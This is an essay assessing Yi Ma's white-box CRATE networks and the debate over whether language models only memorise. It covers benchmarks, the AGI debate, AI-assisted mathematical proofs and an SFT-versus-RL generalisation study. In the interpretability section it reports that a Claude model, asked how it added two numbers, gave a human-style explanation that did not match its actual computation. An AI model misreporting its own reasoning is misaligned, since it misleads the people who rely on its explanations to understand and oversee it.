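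In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues, including Ma, traced the problem to the sparsifying step, which has only an eighth as many weights as the dense network it replaces. They made the dictionary four times wider, used a second dictionary to turn the sparse code back into a token, and added the result to the original token instead of replacing that token. Under one training set-up, these changes raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%. The largest model in their main ImageNet comparison reached 85.1% after training on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images.

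That is a large improvement, but CRATE still trailed the standard ViT. With patches of the same size, the improved Base model scored 81.2% and ViT-Base scored 84.0%. The 85.1% came from a larger model with much smaller patches, which need more computation. Yang and colleagues also trained a still larger model on pairs of images and text, and a standard ViT of the same size did better. They argue that the changes preserve the network's mathematical interpretation. But the new step has two separate matrices of the same size as those in a standard dense network, and the same kind of shortcut connection, which means much of the improvement came from making CRATE more like the transformer.

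CRATE is further behind in language. Yu and colleagues trained a version with 60 million weights to predict the next token and compared it with a 64-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained with the same set-up. On ordinary web text, CRATE's average penalty was 3.37 and GPT-2's was 3.04, so CRATE typically gave the correct token about 28% less probability. In one example, after the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a standard GPT-2 gave "Mary" a probability of 59%, while CRATE gave it 28% and gave "the" slightly more.

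Yang and colleagues' improved design reached 3.14 with 120 million weights, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 with 124 million, although they had completed only 55% of the planned training. In 2026 Buchanan and colleagues derived a CRATE for text, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Yu and colleagues had imposed that restriction by adapting the image network.

Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that his group had scaled CRATE only to about the size of GPT-2 for language and to ImageNet for images, because that was all it could afford. He also said that CRATE is "very much on par" with ViT at similar sizes and that his group had never put much engineering into it. Limited resources explain why nobody knows how a very large CRATE would perform, but not why CRATE does worse than a GPT-2 of the same size with the same training set-up. Yu and colleagues describe the networks as slightly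 worse than black-box models and write that "a gap persists". On this evidence, CRATE is a working alternative for research on small models but can't yet be called an alternative to today's large language models.

### New designs from the same objective

A theory is more useful if it leads to something new instead of only explaining the transformer after the fact. The best example of a new design is the Token Statistics Transformer, or ToST. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In *Token Statistics Transformer*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) replaced the determinants in Rᶜ with a simpler expression, which they proved is never smaller than the original and equals it when the tokens line up with suitable directions. The new expression needs only the tokens' total strength along each direction.

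A step that lowers this expression rescales each token's coordinates using those totals, without comparing pairs of tokens, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. In tests on images, language and long sequences, ToST performed about as well as standard transformers and used less time and memory. Ma acknowledges that other researchers had reached linear-time designs, such as Mamba, by trial and error. ToST shows that his objective can lead to a design quite unlike ordinary attention. When the interviewer asked why companies were not using it, Ma answered that scaling involves other factors and that his group lacked the resources to prove the case.

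Ma's group has also used the coding rate without white-box layers. DINO, a method from Meta, trains a network on unlabelled images by giving two copies of it different crops of the same picture and rewarding them for producing similar codes. The copies could end up giving every picture the same code, which DINO avoids with a delicate set of adjustments. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes many of these adjustments and adds a single term that rewards a high coding rate. Identical codes have a low coding rate, so the term directly penalises giving every picture the same code.

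They report that the simplified method, SimDINO, is easier to train and learns better representations than the original. This is good evidence that the coding rate is a useful training objective, but the results don't test CRATE's layers, because SimDINO uses a standard vision transformer. Ma, who lists the company TranscEngram among his affiliations on the paper, told Machine Learning Street Talk that his group had scaled this method further than any of its others. He also believed that Meta and Google were working on larger versions.

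### What "white-box" guarantees

Yu and colleagues call a network white-box when people understand the motivation and structure of each layer. Knowing what a layer is for is not enough to predict what a trained model will do, because that also depends on the millions of numbers that training puts into the matrices. For example, the derivation of CRATE doesn't imply that the model would prefer "the" to "Mary".

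The group has some evidence that trained CRATE networks are easier to inspect. Yu and colleagues gave a trained network a picture of a horse and picked out four heads near the end of the network that seemed to have a clear meaning. In pictures of other animals, the same heads responded to legs, bodies, faces and ears. In the interview, Ma made the broader claim that each head specializes in some visual pattern, and said his group does not see this in ViT. Four heads that researchers chose by eye are not enough to establish that broader claim. Ma also said that large standard models probably learn such features too, but in places that are harder to find.

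Yu and colleagues also used the networks' internal codes to locate objects in 5,000 photographs, without training them for the task. Among networks trained to classify images, CRATE-Base scored 1.3 out of 100 and a larger ViT scored 0.4. When the networks were trained with DINO, CRATE scored 1.6 and a ViT of similar size scored 2.4. CRATE's design made objects easier to find after classification training, but DINO helped the standard transformer more.

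*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) found that individual units in a CRATE language model responded more consistently and distinctively than those in a standard transformer. The model was again worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, possibly because of the sparsifying step. If so, some of the gain in interpretability comes with a loss in performance.

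These findings support the modest claim that researchers understand what the layers are for, although the attention step, as derived, can make the objective worse. They do not show that anyone can predict how a trained CRATE will behave from its design. The evidence about heads and units came from examining networks after training, which is also how researchers study black-box models.

At the end of their longer paper, Yu and colleagues write that large AI models are "unlikely to do anything beyond purely mechanical data compression" and interpolation. Their derivation can't support this. It shows that a compression objective, with several approximations, can lead to a layer that resembles attention. But a standard transformer has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and Hu and colleagues point out that sparse rate reduction is not properly defined for such a network. Even if every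 layer did compress its input, that would not establish what a long stack of such layers can or cannot work out.

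## Do language models only memorise? The opposing case and the evidence

Ma holds that brains gain knowledge by compressing what they sense, and his opponents can apply this principle of parsimony to text. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A network could store the product of every pair, but the method of multiplication takes far less room. If the network has a limited number of weights and has to predict any of the products, it does better to learn the method. A program that has to predict the last page of a detective story may likewise do best to keep track of who was where. Past some level of accuracy, the most compact way to predict a text may be to model what the text describes.

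The argument gives a reason why training would favour such a model, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Predicting most text doesn't require exact multiplication, and a rough shortcut may work almost as well. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which one it has learned.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a pattern of activity inside the network that was associated with Texas and contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore combined two facts through an intermediate step rather than simply recalling a sentence about Dallas.

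The same study also gives some support to Ma's doubts. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it imitated a human explanation and described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The researchers' tools gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these findings are examples of what happens in a model, not a survey.

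### Performance or mechanism?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean enough breadth and depth of ability, judged against people. Breadth means competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within each one.

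Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarised. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, but did not require the third because few people reach it either.

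Chen and colleagues also start from a premise very close to Ma's, that language is "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". They think this makes text a rich source of knowledge, whereas Ma thinks it means that a model trained on text receives only the finished code.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to judging intelligence by behaviour. They argue that the term AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that companies can train models to do well on particular tests. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes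 from this that pigeons reason abstractly.

The pigeon example weakens Chen and colleagues' argument less than it seems to. People doubt that pigeons reason abstractly largely because pigeons fail at other tasks, and those failures are also evidence from performance. An objection about mechanism is most useful when it predicts where a system will fail. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have one good example, a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer.

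Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 estimates of how many workplace tasks AI could do, and a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimates are several model generations old, and productivity depends on how quickly firms change as well as what models can do.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought, because engineers design language models to produce such text. He makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't, and accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line belongs with code, because its correctness doesn't depend on whether it impresses a reader.

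### Creating a new theorem

Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk in 2025 that nobody understands the mechanism that lets people create a new mathematical theorem. He could not have known then what language models would do in mathematics the following year.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the proof itself.

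Alpöge did a good deal of the work, which he describes in a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had been combining two very different ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he gave Claude's proposal to link together a chain of constructions called theta lifts, with a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. He expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

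A second result involved less human help. The problem 3-SAT asks whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*, and computer scientists had built many other results on this assumption. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The company labelled the paper as mainly AI-generated and said people understood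 some parts of it.

These results refute the claim that language models can only reproduce what people have already worked out. In their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI solutions to open problems as fast recombination of existing techniques, and pointed out that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That part of the reply now looks dated, because the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were both well known.

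The charge of recombination is harder to assess. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) includes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But human proofs also draw on earlier work, and a combination nobody had thought of can be the new idea. Earlier, in August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question about the primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that the question had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

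Ma's position can still be defended in a narrower form. He uses "memorise" broadly enough to allow for original output, so even a new theorem doesn't contradict him outright. We also can't tell from a correct proof how the model produced it. The proof might have come from understanding why each step had to follow, or from making many guesses and discarding the failures, which would be closer to how Ma describes evolution.

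Blind guessing is not a plausible explanation for the 3-SAT algorithm, however. Fourteen million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels, which is very little text for finding such an argument by chance. Something in the model must have guided it towards promising ideas. Ma would want to know what that was, and this is easier to study now than when only people proved theorems. Researchers can stop a language model partway through its work, change one part and run it again, as Lindsey and colleagues did on a small scale, but they can't do this with a mathematician's brain.

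Ma's idea of abstraction includes inventing axioms as well as proving theorems. The Riemann proof starts from definitions and axioms that people had already written into Lean's mathematical library. It shows that a model can contribute to very deep deduction, but the model did not choose the axioms.

Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics. A proof checker rejects a wrong step at once, whereas experimental results are noisy and researchers have to judge how much they show. Success with proofs therefore doesn't guarantee success in experimental science.

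### What reinforcement learning adds

Some of the best evidence on memorisation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), on which Ma is the last author. The paper compares two ways to train a model further after it has learned from general text: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model copies worked answers, and reinforcement learning (RL).

They used a Llama model with 11 billion weights that takes both text and images, and gave it two tasks. The first was a card game in which the model had to make 24 by doing arithmetic on the values of four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, with a king, a 4, a 3 and a 2, a solution under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2, but under the new rule it could be 13 + 4 × 2 + 3. A model that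 had only learned solutions from training would give wrong answers.

The second task was to follow written directions through real city streets. The model learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to give them as turns, such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues ran two versions of each task, one with text descriptions and one with images. They applied RL and SFT to the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation for each.

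| Task under the new rule | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual moves that were correct. SFT did not help, and in the text version of the navigation task it almost destroyed an ability the model already had. RL improved every score, but its gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed to solve about 85% of games.

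RL had limits as well. Without some SFT first, this model rambled so much that RL had nothing useful to reward. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper, looks for the answer in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. If that explanation is right, the contrast between memorising with SFT and generalising with RL depends partly on which examples a model learns from, and is not a fixed property of the two methods.

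The experiment doesn't fit well with Ma's later remarks to Machine Learning Street Talk, where he grouped SFT and RL together as ways to make models emulate how people solve problems. That describes SFT well, but in this study RL rewarded correct outcomes however the model reached them, and the improvement carried over to rules the model had not been trained on. Chu and colleagues wrote that RL learns "generalizable rules".

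They also defined memorisation much more narrowly, as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples. On that definition, a model that solves the card game under a new rule is not memorising. They cited earlier work on how language models plan their answers to school mathematics problems as "compelling evidence of generalization". Ma was one of nine authors and may not have chosen every phrase, but his broader claim that language models memorise depends on a definition that his own experimental work did not use.

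Changing the rule and checking what the model can still do is a practical way to tell one kind of learning from another. The test measures performance, but it also reveals something about how the model gets its answers. This evidence doesn't show that the Llama model understood why its sums were right.

### Seeing and understanding space

Ma illustrated a weakness in current AI with *Eyes Wide Shut?*, a 2024 paper by Tong, Liu and colleagues, including Ma. They collected 150 pairs of images that people could easily tell apart but that CLIP, an image encoder used in many models of the time, encoded almost identically. They then asked models and people simple questions about the details that differed. An answer counted only if it was correct for both images in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. People scored 95.7%, Gemini 40.7% and GPT-4V 38.7%.

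Because of how they chose the images, many of the errors are weak evidence about whether a language model can reason about space. The encoder had discarded details before the language model received anything. The errors are better evidence for Ma's theory. His closed loop, in which a system regenerates what it saw from its code, is meant to catch this kind of fault, where an encoder gives two visibly different images the same code.

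The navigation task separates the two problems more clearly. Ma had praised people's ability to switch, within one sentence, between turning right and heading south. After RL, the Llama model made a similar switch from compass directions to turns. It got 91.8% of its moves right when it read descriptions of the streets, but 45.0% when it had to look at the streets. Much of the difficulty was in seeing, and RL helped with that too. In a separate test of whole routes, where the rules stayed the same, Chu and colleagues trained the model on images of New York and tested it on other cities. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, compared with a previous best of 44.0%.

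### Learning from experience

Ma's definition of intelligence requires a system to revise its own knowledge. Chu and colleagues included a small version of this process in their training. After each attempt, a separate program told the model whether its answer was valid, and the model could try again using the record of its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. With the same total computation, training with one check raised the score under the new card rule by 0.48 points, while training with ten raised it by 5.99. The feedback helped the model learn something it could apply to a new rule. But the feedback came from a separate program, whereas Ma wants a system that can find its errors by comparing its own codes.

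Many products also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, which changes what the model reads but not its weights. If a model with fixed weights discovers a new algorithm, it will start its next task without that algorithm unless a person or program puts it in the prompt or developers add it to the training data.
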